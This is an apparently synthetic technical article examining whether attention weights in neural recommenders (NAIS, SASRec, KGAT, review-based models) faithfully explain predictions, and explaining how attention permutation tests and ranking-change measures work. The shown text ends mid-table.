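# Attention weights as explanations in neural recommender systems, and what permutation tests show

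## How recommenders use attention, and what a faithful explanation is

A recommender system suggests items to people, such as films, products or news stories, based on what they and others have watched, bought, clicked or rated. Many neural recommenders contain an attention mechanism, which takes a weighted average of inputs such as the user's past items, reviews, or neighbouring nodes in a graph. The weights in that average, called attention weights, are non-negative and sum to one. Researchers often present them as the reason for a recommendation, so the film with the largest weight becomes the X in "recommended because you watched X". Since 2019 researchers have disputed whether attention weights can explain a model's output in this way, first for text models and later for recommenders.

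### From a history to a ranked list

A neural recommender stores a vector for every item, typically a list of 64 or 128 numbers that training adjusts. The model combines the vectors of the items a user has already interacted with, called history items, into a single vector that represents the user's taste. It then scores each candidate item, an item it might recommend, by comparing that item's vector with the user's. The comparison is often a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results). The candidates with the highest scores form the ranked list. Large services split this work into stages. *Deep Interest Network for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes how the e-commerce company Alibaba does this for advertisements. A matching stage draws up a list of candidates, and a ranking stage predicts the chance that the user will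 click on each one.

A recommender can use attention to combine the items in a user's history. An older model, FISM, gives every history item the same weight, while its successor, NAIS, gives each one a weight that depends on the candidate item. *Deep Item-based Collaborative Filtering for Top-N Recommendation* (2018) describes both models. Newer work still uses NAIS as a baseline, for instance *An Adaptive, Context-Aware, and Stacked Attention Network-Based Recommendation System* (2026).

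### The attention formula

Chaudhari, Mithal and colleagues (2020), in *An Attentive Survey of Attention Models*, explain attention through a regression method from 1964, which predicts the value of a new case by averaging the known cases, with more weight on the relevant ones. Neural attention keeps the average and learns the weighting from data. It needs a query vector $q$, which represents what the model is currently computing, and for each input $j$ a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. The calculation has three steps:

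$$e_j = a(q, k_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_l \exp(e_l)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

The function $a$ gives each input a raw score. The softmax turns these scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which are positive and sum to one. The output $c$ is the weighted average of the value vectors.

This example uses invented numbers to show what an attention weight is. A user has watched *Alien*, *Gravity* and *Paddington*, and a model like NAIS scores *Interstellar* as a candidate. "Match" is the dot product of a watched film's vector and the candidate's.

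| History film | Raw score | Attention weight | Match with *Interstellar* | Weight × match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Alien* | 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| *Gravity* | 1 | 0.24 | 2.0 | 0.49 |
| *Paddington* | 0 | 0.09 | −1.0 | −0.09 |

The last column adds up to the candidate's score, 0.47. *Alien* has two thirds of the weight but supplies only about a seventh of the score, nearly all of which comes from *Gravity*. This can happen because NAIS computes the weight with a small neural network of its own, separately from the match. If the raw score were simply the match, the two columns would at least rank the films in the same order. The numbers in this example were chosen to exaggerate the gap, and its size in trained models has to be measured.

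### Four places where recommenders use it

The example is a case of pooling over history items. Models of this kind differ mainly in what serves as the query. According to *A Survey on Accuracy-oriented Neural Recommendation* (2021), the weights in Attentive Collaborative Filtering depend on the user, while those in NAIS depend on the candidate. Zhou and colleagues' Deep Interest Network also uses the candidate. They describe a young mother who has recently browsed a woollen coat, T-shirts, earrings, a tote bag, a leather handbag and a child's coat. When the candidate is a new handbag, the tote bag and the leather handbag should get large weights. Zhou and colleagues leave out the softmax because they want the sum of the weights to reflect how strong the user's interest is. The weights therefore need not sum to one, so a weight of 0.4 can't be read as 40 per cent of the total.

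Self-attention is the second use. Here every item in the history supplies a query as well as a key and a value. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, introduced SASRec, a sequential recommender (one that predicts the next item from the ordered list of past ones) based on the Transformer, an architecture from machine translation. SASRec adds a vector for the position in the list to each item's vector, and three learned matrices turn the result into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, with one row per item. The attention layer then computes

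$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors and the division keeps the raw scores from growing too large. A mask blocks every link from an item to later items, since otherwise the training task would give away its own answer. A small feed-forward network follows, and the whole block repeats, usually once. The vector at the last position, after the last block, goes into a dot product with each candidate's vector.

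BERT4Rec (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) removes the mask, so each item can draw on items both before and after it. The model is trained to fill in items hidden at random in the history. To make a recommendation, it appends a placeholder to the history and uses the placeholder's final vector. Published comparisons of the two models have produced conflicting results. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) concludes that BERT4Rec reaches state-of-the-art accuracy only with enough training time. Both models remain standard, and Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) chose them for *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* because practitioners use them widely.

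Two features of these models complicate any reading of their weights. The first is that there are many weights to choose from. A Transformer layer usually runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. The versions that Pandey and colleagues trained have two layers of four heads, which produce eight 200-by-200 tables of weights for a history of 200 films. Researchers commonly use the row for the final position, or combine the layers with a method such as attention rollout. The second feature, which gets less notice, is that SASRec and BERT4Rec finish computing their weights before any candidate enters the calculation. Every film in the recommended list shares the same weights, so a "because you watched X" explanation based on them would have the same X for every film. NAIS and the Deep Interest Network do not have this problem.

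The third use is attention over graph neighbours. *KGAT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) joins users, items and facts about items into one graph, with links such as the one between Hugh Jackman and the film *Logan*. The model updates each node's vector with a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors. Each weight depends on the type of link and on how close the two nodes are in a space specific to that type, and a softmax makes the weights around each node sum to one. Repeating the update carries information across several links, for example from a director through an older film to a user. Wang and colleagues suggest treating the flow of attention as the explanation, which would then be a path through the graph.

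Some models predict ratings from written reviews. *Asymmetrical Hierarchical Networks with Attentive Interactions for Interpretable Review-Based Recommendation* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2020) applies attention first over the sentences in each review and then over the reviews. An item's sentences get more weight when they are informative about its overall rating, while a user's sentences get more weight when they closely match something in the item's reviews. *NRPA* (2019) derives the query from the user's identity, so the same review can get different weights for different users. The natural explanation in these models is a highlighted sentence or review.

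### Routes that bypass the weights

In all four uses the weighted average is one stage in a longer calculation, and information can reach the output without passing through it.

The simplest way for information to bypass attention is through a vector assigned to each user or item. Dong and colleagues add one to capture what reviews miss, such as a picky user's tendency to give low ratings across the board. Their model combines this vector with the output of the attention layers just before the prediction. *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021) does the same with its user and item vectors, although it calls its model a white box. In the Deep Interest Network, the user's age and gender and the time of day go straight to the later layers. Kang and McAuley tried adding a user vector to SASRec but saw no improvement, so the standard version doesn't have one.

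SASRec also has skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Kang and McAuley included them because the last item a user visited is often the best clue to the next, and skip connections let that item's vector reach the top of the network largely intact. The most recent film can therefore dominate a prediction even when its attention weight is close to zero. KGAT has a similar path, since each node combines its own vector with the average over its neighbours.

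The feed-forward networks after attention also matter, because they are non-linear and can amplify one part of the average and cancel another. Stacking blocks also makes it less clear which item a weight refers to. After SASRec's first block, the vector at the third position contains information from the first two films, so a weight on that position in the second block applies to a mix of all three films.

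In the extreme case, the prediction depends only on these other routes. The model would then produce the same ranking whatever the attention weights were, so the weights would explain nothing. An attention permutation test checks for roughly this situation by shuffling the weights inside a trained model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Is attention explanation?* (Baumhauer, 2021), a master's thesis on sequential recommenders, gives two reasons why attention weights are appealing as explanations. The weights require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them to make its prediction. They are also part of the model, whereas an explanation that a separate method constructs afterwards needs an argument that it describes the model correctly. The saving in computation can be large. Calculating exact Shapley values, one of the alternatives below, requires a score for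 every subset of the history, and a history of 50 items has about $10^{15}$ subsets.

The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the construction guarantees only that $\alpha_j$ is the coefficient of input $j$ in a particular average. It doesn't guarantee that the coefficient measures how much input $j$ mattered to the final score, and for *Alien* in the table above it does not, even though that example has no bypass routes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more generally, in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that "inherent interpretability" is a claim until someone verifies it, and that such explanations should face the same tests as any other.

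They also distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, a distinction central to the dispute. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. "Recommended because you watched *Alien*" is a plausible explanation for *Interstellar*, since both are science fiction set in space, but in the example it is not faithful, because *Alien* contributed very little. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A model may recommend a war film because many people who watched a certain baking show went on to watch it. "Because you watched the baking show" would then be faithful, but most users would take it for a mistake.

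Explanations written in sentences can sound plausible without reflecting how the system made its prediction. *FIRE* (Sani, Meskin and colleagues, 2025) examined models that learn to explain by imitating user reviews. For one hotel, such a model produced "the pool is nice". A model trained to imitate reviews can write this even if the pool had no effect on the predicted rating.

Asking users therefore cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help people make better decisions, but it would not show which words the model used. Similarly, a streaming service that always explained a recommendation by naming another film of the same genre might win more clicks and trust, regardless of how its recommender chose the film. The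 survey *Explainable Recommendation* (2018) separates the effects of explanations on users, such as persuasion and satisfaction, from how faithfully they describe the mechanism that produced the recommendation.

Fidelity is harder to measure than persuasion because there is no independent record of the model's real reasons to check an explanation against. Researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their conclusions can therefore vary between tasks and models. One common assumption, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify behind most heat maps, is that each input contributes independently of the rest. Softmax attention violates this assumption. If *Gravity* were the only film in the history, it would give *Interstellar* a score of 2.0, but it adds just 0.49 alongside the other two. Jacovi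 and Goldberg also argue against judging explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation simplifies the model and will therefore fail on some input. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs.

### Gradients, leave-one-out and Shapley values

Most tests of attention weights compare them with some other measure of importance, and three of these recur.

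Gradient-based importance measures how strongly a candidate's score responds to a small change in a history item's vector. This response may not predict how much the score would change if the history item were removed.

Leave-one-out importance is the change in the score when one history item is removed. When *Alien* is removed, the softmax redistributes its weight to the other two films and the score of *Interstellar* rises from 0.47 to 1.19, so the film with the most attention was lowering the score.

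An item's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all subsets of the other items, and it can be positive or negative. If an empty history scores zero, the values in the example are 1.28 for *Gravity*, −0.28 for *Alien* and −0.54 for *Paddington*.

Attention weights have no sign, so Baumhauer compares them with absolute Shapley values. Of the three films, *Alien* has the largest attention weight but the smallest absolute Shapley value.

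## Heat maps, case studies and the removal of review text

Most papers that propose an attention-based recommender support its explanations with a heat map. The researchers shade a user's past items or review sentences by attention weight and point out that the darkest ones make sense. These heat maps are evidence that the weights follow a plausible pattern, and the papers below differ in how thoroughly they test whether that pattern affects the predictions.

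### A sleep aid and its reviews

Dong and colleagues illustrate AHN, their model with attention over sentences and reviews, using one customer and a sleep aid from Amazon's health category. The customer's reviews of krill oil and a pain relief patch get more weight than a review of laundry detergent. Among the sleep aid's reviews, two that discuss the medicine get more weight than one that discusses only the packaging. Within the top reviews, the customer's most heavily weighted sentences show concern about taste and a liking for softgels that are easy to swallow, and the product's most heavily weighted sentences praise it on both counts. AHN predicted a rating of 4.4, and the customer gave a 5. Dong and colleagues conclude that the weights are meaningful and that they explain the prediction.

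The first conclusion is fair for this example, but the second doesn't follow from it. AHN sets the weight of a user's sentence $p$ by its match with the item's reviews:

$$\alpha^u_p \propto \exp\left(\max_q\, G_{pq}\,\alpha^v_q\right),$$

where $G_{pq}$ is a learned measure of how well the sentence matches sentence $q$ in the item's reviews, and $\alpha^v_q$ is the attention weight on that item sentence. The heat map confirms that this matching works as designed. It doesn't show that the matched sentences raised the rating, which also depends on the user and item vectors that bypass the attention layers. Nor does the accuracy of this one prediction help much, since a model that answered 4.4 for every customer would have done equally well here.

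There is also the matter of selection. The health dataset has 346,355 reviews, and Dong and colleagues don't say how they chose the pair.

Their paper also reports something closer to a test, in which they replaced the attention over the item's sentences and reviews with a plain average and measured the mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted and actual ratings). The error rose by 0.4 to 2.6 per cent on four datasets, so the learned weighting helps modestly. But this compares the average accuracy of two models, and it can't show whether the sentence about softgels mattered to this customer's 4.4 rating.

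### Average weights in a re-ranking model

A heat map that averages over many users avoids the problem of the hand-picked example. *Personalized Re-ranking for Recommendation* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents several such maps for PRM, a model from Alibaba that reorders a list of up to 30 items from an earlier ranking stage. PRM applies self-attention to the items in the list, so its attention weights connect candidates with one another. A separate pretrained network supplies information about the user's past behaviour.

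Pei and colleagues averaged the weights over their test data. Items in similar categories attend strongly to each other. Men's shoes are tied more closely to women's shoes than to computers, while computers, mobile phones and home appliances form a cluster. Items with similar prices also share larger weights. When the weights are grouped by position, the item in 30th place gets a larger weight from the item at the top of the list than from the item in 26th place, which is much nearer. Pei and colleagues read these weights as the "mutual influences" between items.

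The patterns are sensible, and averaging makes it unlikely that they are flukes. The trouble is with the word "influence". If attention weights sum to one, the weighted average that an item receives equals its own value vector plus a shift from each other item:

$$c = v_{\text{self}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{self}} \alpha_j\,(v_j - v_{\text{self}}).$$

An item with a value vector close to $v_{\text{self}}$ produces almost no shift, even if its weight is large. In an invented example with single numbers in place of vectors, a men's shoe has the value 1.0, a women's shoe 1.1 and a computer −3.0. The men's shoe's attention weights are 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for the women's shoe and 0.1 for the computer. The women's shoe then shifts the average by 0.04 and the computer shifts it by −0.4, which is ten times the effect with a quarter of the weight. Similar items may well have similar value vectors, in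 which case the dark blocks of a category heat map would mark where attention has the least effect. Whether this happens in PRM depends on its trained value vectors, which the heat maps don't show.

Pei and colleagues give better evidence about position elsewhere in the paper. PRM adds a vector for each item's place in the original list, and they tested the model without these vectors on a public dataset of Yahoo search results. Mean average precision, which measures how near the top the relevant results appear, fell from 65.60 to 64.73 per cent. That is most of PRM's lead over DLCM, an older re-ranking model that scored 64.50. PRM clearly uses the original order, but this result doesn't show that the order acts through the attention weights, because the position vectors also feed into the value vectors and the later layers.

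### RecPIE and the share that equal weights would give

A more recent example, RecPIE, predicts how people will rate places on Google Maps (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025, *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*). A large language model first writes two short texts, one on why the person might like the place and one on why they might not. RecPIE turns each text into a vector and passes both through an attention layer with three other vectors, which represent the person, the place and the person's past visits. A feed-forward network then computes the rating.

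Wang and colleagues report that the two explanations together receive about 39 per cent of the attention, and they take this as a sign that the explanations play a substantial role. But the layer has five inputs, and equal weights would give any two of them 40 per cent, so the figure is not evidence for that role. On three further datasets, of hotels, restaurants and films, the share was between 30 and 40 per cent, again no higher than an even split. The explanations could still matter, since a layer with equal weights passes them on to the rest of the network.

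Wang and colleagues also found that the positive explanation gets more attention than the negative one for places rated four or five stars, and that the weight shifts towards the negative one for places rated one to three stars. An even split of attention couldn't produce this pattern, which recurs on all three further datasets. They call it direct evidence that the model selects the more informative explanation for each prediction.

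Another explanation is that the weights and the rating have a common cause. The attention layer computes its weights from the same five vectors that the rest of the network uses for the rating. If those vectors already indicate that the person will like the place, both the weights and the rating can follow that signal, even if the weights have little effect on the rating. A correlation between the weights and the ratings fits both explanations. Distinguishing them requires changing the weights while keeping the vectors fixed.

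Two of the paper's own comparisons suggest that the attention weights contribute less to RecPIE's accuracy than the text of the explanations does. RecPIE has a root mean squared error of 0.2976, against 0.3077 for the best competing model. When Wang and colleagues swapped its recommendation network for one without the attention layer, the error rose only to 0.2999, so the model kept about three quarters of its improvement over that competitor. When they instead replaced the explanation vectors with freely trainable vectors of the same size, the error rose to 0.3075, and the model lost almost all of the improvement.

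In the paper's case study, RecPIE predicted that someone with a history of restaurants and speciality drinks shops would rate a coffee shop 4.83, and the person gave it a 5. The positive explanation, about the shop's community atmosphere, has an attention value of 0.92, and the negative one, about noise, has 0.11. According to the caption, these values indicate how much each explanation influences the predicted rating. They add up to 1.03, so they can't be shares of a single total, although the paper refers readers to the same averages that produce the 39 per cent. It is hard to say what 0.92 means without knowing what it is a fraction of.

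Wang and colleagues tested the wording of the explanations in other ways. In a study with 566 participants, people chose RecPIE's explanation from a set of five as the most informative 61.5 per cent of the time, which measures plausibility. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed places from a person's history and recorded the change in the predicted rating. Removing a place that the explanation named changed the rating 1.71 times as much as removing one that it didn't name. This is evidence that the text is related to what the model uses, but it concerns which places the text mentions and has no bearing on the 0.92.

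### Attention share as "decision faithfulness"

*Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (Le, Yin and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison with equal weights explicitly. It uses a language model that writes out its reasoning before it rates an item, describing first the user, then the item, then how well the two match. Producing this reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computation, so Le and colleagues shortened it by up to 24.3 per cent by blending the model's parameters with those of a second model that gives ratings directly. To avoid damaging the predictions, they needed to know which attention heads to leave mostly unchanged.

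One of their criteria is a score that they call decision faithfulness. For each head they add up the attention that runs from the final rating back to three regions of the preceding text, and compute

$$\text{faith} = \frac{m_{\text{match}}}{m_{\text{match}} + m_{\text{analysis}} + m_{\text{prompt}}}.$$

Here $m_{\text{match}}$ is the attention on the passage about the match, $m_{\text{analysis}}$ the attention on the descriptions of the user and the item, and $m_{\text{prompt}}$ the attention on the original input. Each is an average over 500 examples that the model rated correctly. A negligible constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The score's name is unfortunate because it implies that attending to a passage is the same as relying on it, though Le and colleagues do describe the score as a proxy.

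A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would still score above zero, because the match passage takes up part of the text. Le and colleagues put this uniform-attention baseline at about 0.036 on Amazon music reviews and 0.048 on Yelp reviews. A head with a score of 0.04 therefore shows no clear preference for the match passage, while a head with 0.4 gives it eight to eleven times its even share. Papers with heat maps seldom include such a baseline, though adding one would take little effort. Le and colleagues use theirs more narrowly, to prove that subtracting it from every head's score would leave the merged model unchanged, because the subtraction rescales every head's protection by the same factor.

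Their case is stronger than the others because they also intervened in the trained model. They replaced one passage of the reasoning at a time with filler text of the same length and measured how far the probabilities of the possible ratings moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the music data, the divergence was 0.052 for the match passage, 0.010 for the description of the user and 0.008 for the description of the item. On all three of their datasets, the match passage had at least three times the effect of either description. This shows, without relying on attention, that the rating depends on the match passage.

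Le and colleagues then took the 5 per cent of heads with the highest faithfulness scores, 29 out of 576, and replaced each head's output with its average. The model's loss on held-out examples rose 7 to 11 times as much as when they did the same to randomly chosen heads. These heads matter, but it is unclear whether this is because they attend to the match passage, since the replacement removes everything specific to the example that a head carries. The selected heads also all lie in the first 24 of the model's 36 layers, whereas Le and colleagues matched the random heads only in number. Disrupting earlier layers may do more damage regardless of what the heads attend to.

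The score made little difference in the merging itself. Without it, the average error in the predicted rating rose from 0.5348 to 0.5350 on the music data and fell from 0.7564 to 0.7544 on Yelp, although a measure that penalises large errors got a little worse on both.

### Do the highlighted reviews affect accuracy?

A model can highlight the right sentence in a review and still make little use of reviews. Sachdeva and McAuley (2020), in *How Useful are Reviews for Recommendation?*, examined how much an earlier generation of models used reviews, with data from six categories of Amazon products and a beer review site. The models included DeepCoNN, MPCN and NARRE. DeepCoNN joins all of a user's reviews into one document and all of an item's reviews into another, then predicts the rating from these two documents alone. MPCN also relies only on the text, but uses a form of attention to pick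 out important reviews. NARRE gives each review an attention weight, which its creators offered as a review-level explanation, and adds three learned biases: the overall average rating, how far this user tends to deviate from it, and how far this item does.

Sachdeva and McAuley blanked out a randomly chosen share of the reviews, trained every model on the rest, and repeated this for different shares. DeepCoNN and MPCN performed much worse with fewer reviews. NARRE and DeepCoNN++, their version of DeepCoNN with the biases added, barely changed. Sachdeva and McAuley suspect that the biases are the reason.

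Their main results are consistent with this. They included a baseline made up of only the three biases, which uses no text and can't represent a particular user's preference for a particular kind of product. On the denser versions of their seven datasets, in which every user and item has at least five reviews, NARRE's mean squared error was lower than the baseline's by 2.4 per cent on streaming video and 1.6 per cent on beer. On four others it was lower by less than 1 per cent, and on clothing it was slightly higher. DeepCoNN and MPCN had higher errors than the baseline on all seven.

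These figures also affect how AHN's heat maps can be interpreted. Dong and colleagues used three of the same Amazon categories as Sachdeva and McAuley, set the same five-review minimum, and also trained on a random 80 per cent of the data. They didn't include a bias-only baseline. The table shows mean squared errors from both papers, where lower is better.

| Model | Source of the figures | Toys | Video games | Pet supplies |
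|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biases only, no text | Sachdeva and McAuley | 0.793 | 1.096 | 1.225 |
| NARRE | Sachdeva and McAuley | 0.791 | 1.088 | 1.223 |
| DeepCoNN | Sachdeva and McAuley | 0.830 | 1.150 | 1.276 |
| DeepCoNN | Dong and colleagues | 0.839 | 1.158 | 1.260 |
| AHN | Dong and colleagues | 0.822 | 1.114 | 1.252 |

AHN beats DeepCoNN, as Dong and colleagues report, but in all three categories its error is higher than that of a formula that uses three biases and no text. The comparison is rough, because the two groups each split the data at random and prepared the text differently. Still, their results for DeepCoNN agree to within about 1.3 per cent, while AHN's error is 1.6 to 3.7 per cent higher than the formula's. A model can apparently produce sensible heat maps over reviews without predicting ratings any better than a formula that doesn't use the reviews.

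Reviews can still be useful. On the full datasets, where most users have written very few reviews, a much older method called HFT did well. It uses review text only during training, to shape the vectors it learns for users and items. It reduced the baseline's error by 4.6 per cent on clothing and 4.1 per cent on toys. NARRE also reduced it by 3.2 per cent on the full toys data. Sachdeva and McAuley conclude that reviews can matter but that the neural models of the time made poor use of them. That conclusion concerns models from 2017 and 2018 and shouldn't be carried over to recommenders built on large language models. Replacing the text had clear effects in RecPIE and in the reasoning model that Le and colleagues studied, although in both cases a language model had written that text.

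### The limits of retraining without text

Blanking the reviews and retraining NARRE produces a different model, which can learn to make the same predictions without them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the original model ignores reviews, or that its attention weights over them are meaningless.

Suppose a customer rates everything half a star above the average of 4, and her enthusiasm also shows in her reviews. A model trained with the reviews might learn her generosity from the text and leave her bias term at zero. A model trained without them would set her bias term to 0.5. Both predict 4.5, so they are equally accurate, but the first model's prediction depends on the text, and blanking her reviews after training could lower it to 4. Unchanged accuracy after retraining without reviews therefore shows that other data can replace them, but not whether a model trained with them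 uses them.

Mean squared error is also an average, so it can stay the same while many individual predictions change, if the text brings some closer to the true rating and pushes others further away. Each explanation is for a single prediction, and a highlighted review might be a good reason for a predicted rating that the text did change.

MPCN becomes much less accurate without reviews, which is unsurprising because it has no other information about the user or the item. The drop shows that the model depends on reviews, but not that the reviews it selects matter more than the others. Testing that requires deleting the selected and unselected reviews separately.

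Questions about a particular prediction require experiments on a trained model. Le and colleagues ran one by replacing a passage with filler text to measure how much the rating depended on it. The corresponding experiment for attention weights keeps the text the same and changes the weights.

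## How an attention permutation test works and what it can show

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ran permutation tests on text models. They reasoned that if an attention heat map explains a prediction, moving the attention to other words should change that prediction. When they shuffled the attention weights inside trained models, the output often barely changed. The same procedure works for recommenders with a few adjustments, but it is easy to overinterpret the result, whether or not the output changes.

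### The procedure

For one user and one candidate item, the test has six steps.

1. Run the trained model as usual, and record the attention weights over the history items and the output.
2. Keep the vectors that the weights multiply exactly as they are.
3. Shuffle the weights at random among the history items.
4. Compute the new weighted average, and run the rest of the model on it to get a new output.
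5. Record the distance between the new output and the original one.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there are 100 distances, and take their median.

The test shuffles the attention weights among the history items without retraining the model. Every item still enters the average, and the set of weights stays the same, so if one item had a weight of 0.7 before the shuffle, some item has 0.7 afterwards. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2019) compares shuffling with two other replacements, equal weights for all inputs and random numbers scaled to sum to one. Unlike shuffling, both also change how concentrated the attention is.

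Jain and Wallace repeated the procedure for every example in their test sets and plotted each median against the largest original weight. The plot is useful because shuffling nearly equal weights can't change the output much, so a small median is more surprising when one input held most of the attention.

Sequential recommenders usually pad short histories to a fixed length with blank entries, and the shuffle has to leave these out, or it would move weight from films onto blanks. Stacked layers complicate the test more. Shuffling the weights in SASRec's first block changes the vectors that the second block receives, so the second block computes different weights and the test no longer holds everything else fixed. Only a shuffle in the last block changes one set of weights and nothing else. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in Transformer text models cumulatively across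 layers. That measures how much a model depends on its attention pattern as a whole, but not how much any single weight contributed.

### Measuring the change

Jain and Wallace measured the distance in step 5 with the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TVD}(y, y') = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |y_c - y'_c|,$$

where $y_c$ and $y'_c$ are the probabilities of outcome $c$ before and after the shuffle. It is the total probability that has moved from some outcomes to others, so it runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no outcome in common. For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a user will click, it is simply the change in the probability of a yes. A fall from 0.8 to 0.7 gives a distance of 0.1.

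Total variation distance is less suitable for a model that ranks a whole catalogue. The MovieLens data that Pandey and colleagues used contain 3,706 films. If a shuffle raised the probabilities of 1,500 films by 0.0002 each and lowered those of 1,500 others by the same amount, the distance would be 0.3, which looks large, but the ten films the user sees might not change. Jain and Wallace met a mild form of this problem when they searched for alternative weights that left a prediction almost unchanged. They allowed a distance of 0.05 for question answering but only 0.01 for classification, because small shifts across many possible answers add up.

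A recommender allows more direct measures. The simplest is the change in the candidate's score, but its importance depends on how far apart the candidates' scores are. A change of 0.2 matters a lot if the top hundred candidates score within 0.1 of each other, and very little if their scores are a full point apart. The change in the candidate's rank accounts for this spacing. Matamoros Aragon, Zoppis and Manzoni (2023), in *When Attention Turn To Be Explanation*, scrambled a recommender's attention weights and saw its scores change, but reported no measure of rank.

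Other measures compare whole lists. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, use two of them. The Jaccard similarity of two top-$k$ lists is the number of items they share divided by the number of different items they contain between them. Two top-ten lists with eight items in common score 8/12, or 0.67, whatever the order. Rank-biased overlap takes order into account:

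$$\mathrm{RBO}(A, B) = (1-p)\sum_{d} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:d} \cap B_{1:d}|}{d}.$$

Here $A_{1:d}$ is the first $d$ items of list $A$, and $p$ sets how quickly importance decreases with rank. With the usual $p = 0.9$, swapping the first two items lowers the overlap by 0.1, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by less than 0.005.

If the overlap sum stops at the tenth place, identical lists score only 0.65. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) therefore rescales the measure so that identical lists score 1 and lists with nothing in common score 0. Oh and colleagues say that two randomly ordered lists have an overlap of about 0.5. With $p = 0.9$ and a catalogue of 1,000 items, however, their formula gives about 0.01, so an overlap of 0.3 after a shuffle would still be far above the random level.

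Accuracy is a poor substitute for any of these. Oh and colleagues altered a single interaction in the training data, retrained several recommenders and compared the old and new lists. For TiSASRec, a self-attention model, the mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the item the user chose next) was 0.8212 both times, although the lists had changed considerably. Accuracy depends only on where that one item lands, so it would also stay the same if shuffling the attention weights rearranged all the other items in the list.

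### Other tests that shuffle

The attention permutation test shares its name with a much older statistical method. *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)* (2024) describes the two-sample version. Suppose 20 users saw explanations with their recommendations, 20 did not, and the first group clicked more often. If explanations had no effect, the group labels would be arbitrary, so a statistician pools the 40 users, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of 20, and recomputes the difference in clicks each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the observed one.

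The attention test has no such hypothesis, because nobody supposes that a trained model assigns its weights arbitrarily. The median change is an effect size, not a probability, so more shuffles make it more precise but never statistically significant. A researcher could count how many shuffles give the candidate a score at least as high as the original. That would show whether the trained assignment is unusually favourable to this candidate, but not whether the output is sensitive to the weights.

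Permutation feature importance shuffles one input across users, for example by giving each user somebody else's age, and measures how much accuracy drops over the whole dataset. The attention layer still computes its weights normally from the altered inputs, whereas an attention permutation test keeps the real inputs and shuffles the weights.

A permutation test can also exchange weights between users with histories of the same length, to test whether the weights are specific to each user. Suppose a model assigns weights by position alone and always gives 0.6 to the latest film. Exchanging weights between users would change nothing, because their weights are identical. Shuffling the weights within one history would move the 0.6 to an older film and might change the recommendation completely.

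### The arithmetic of a shuffled average

A formula for the simplest case shows what the test responds to. Take a model with no bypass routes and no layers after the average, like the one in the *Interstellar* example. Its score for a candidate is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the match between history item $i$ and the candidate. A random shuffle is equally likely to give an item any of the $n$ weights, so each item's expected weight is $1/n$. The shuffled scores therefore average $\bar{s}$, the plain mean of the matches, which is also the score that equal weights would give.

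To find their spread, let $a_i = \alpha_i - 1/n$ and $b_i = s_i - \bar{s}$. Both sets of numbers sum to zero, and a shuffled score differs from $\bar{s}$ by $\sum_i a_{\pi(i)} b_i$, where $\pi(i)$ is the item whose old weight item $i$ receives. The variance is the average of the square of this sum. Squaring produces terms for single items and terms for pairs. For a single item, $a_{\pi(i)}^2$ averages $\sum a^2/n$. For two different items, the product $a_{\pi(i)}a_{\pi(j)}$ averages $-\sum a^2/(n(n-1))$, which is negative because a large weight on one item leaves less for the others. The products $b_i b_j$ over all pairs of different items add up to $-\sum b^2$. Putting these together gives

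$$\mathrm{Var}(S') = \frac{\sum_i (\alpha_i - 1/n)^2 \;\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}{n-1},$$

where $S'$ is the score after a shuffle. Mathewson (2026), in *Moments of Magic Squares*, uses the general form of this result, a theorem of Wald and Wolfowitz, to study grids of numbers filled in at random.

The variance is the spread of the weights multiplied by the spread of the matches, so it doesn't depend on which item gets which weight. It is the same whether a model gives its largest weight to the best match or the worst.

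The test measures change from the original score, though, not from the mean. The average squared change is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[(S' - S)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(S') + (S - \bar{s})^2.$$

The term $(S - \bar{s})^2$ does depend on the assignment. It is large when the model's weights put the score far above or below what equal weights would give.

In an invented example, films A, B and C match the candidate with strengths 3, 1 and −1. One model gives them weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for a score of 2.2. Another gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, for a score of 1.2. Shuffling the weights produces the same six scores for both models because they use the same three weights.

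| Weights on A, B, C | Score | Change from 2.2 | Change from 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
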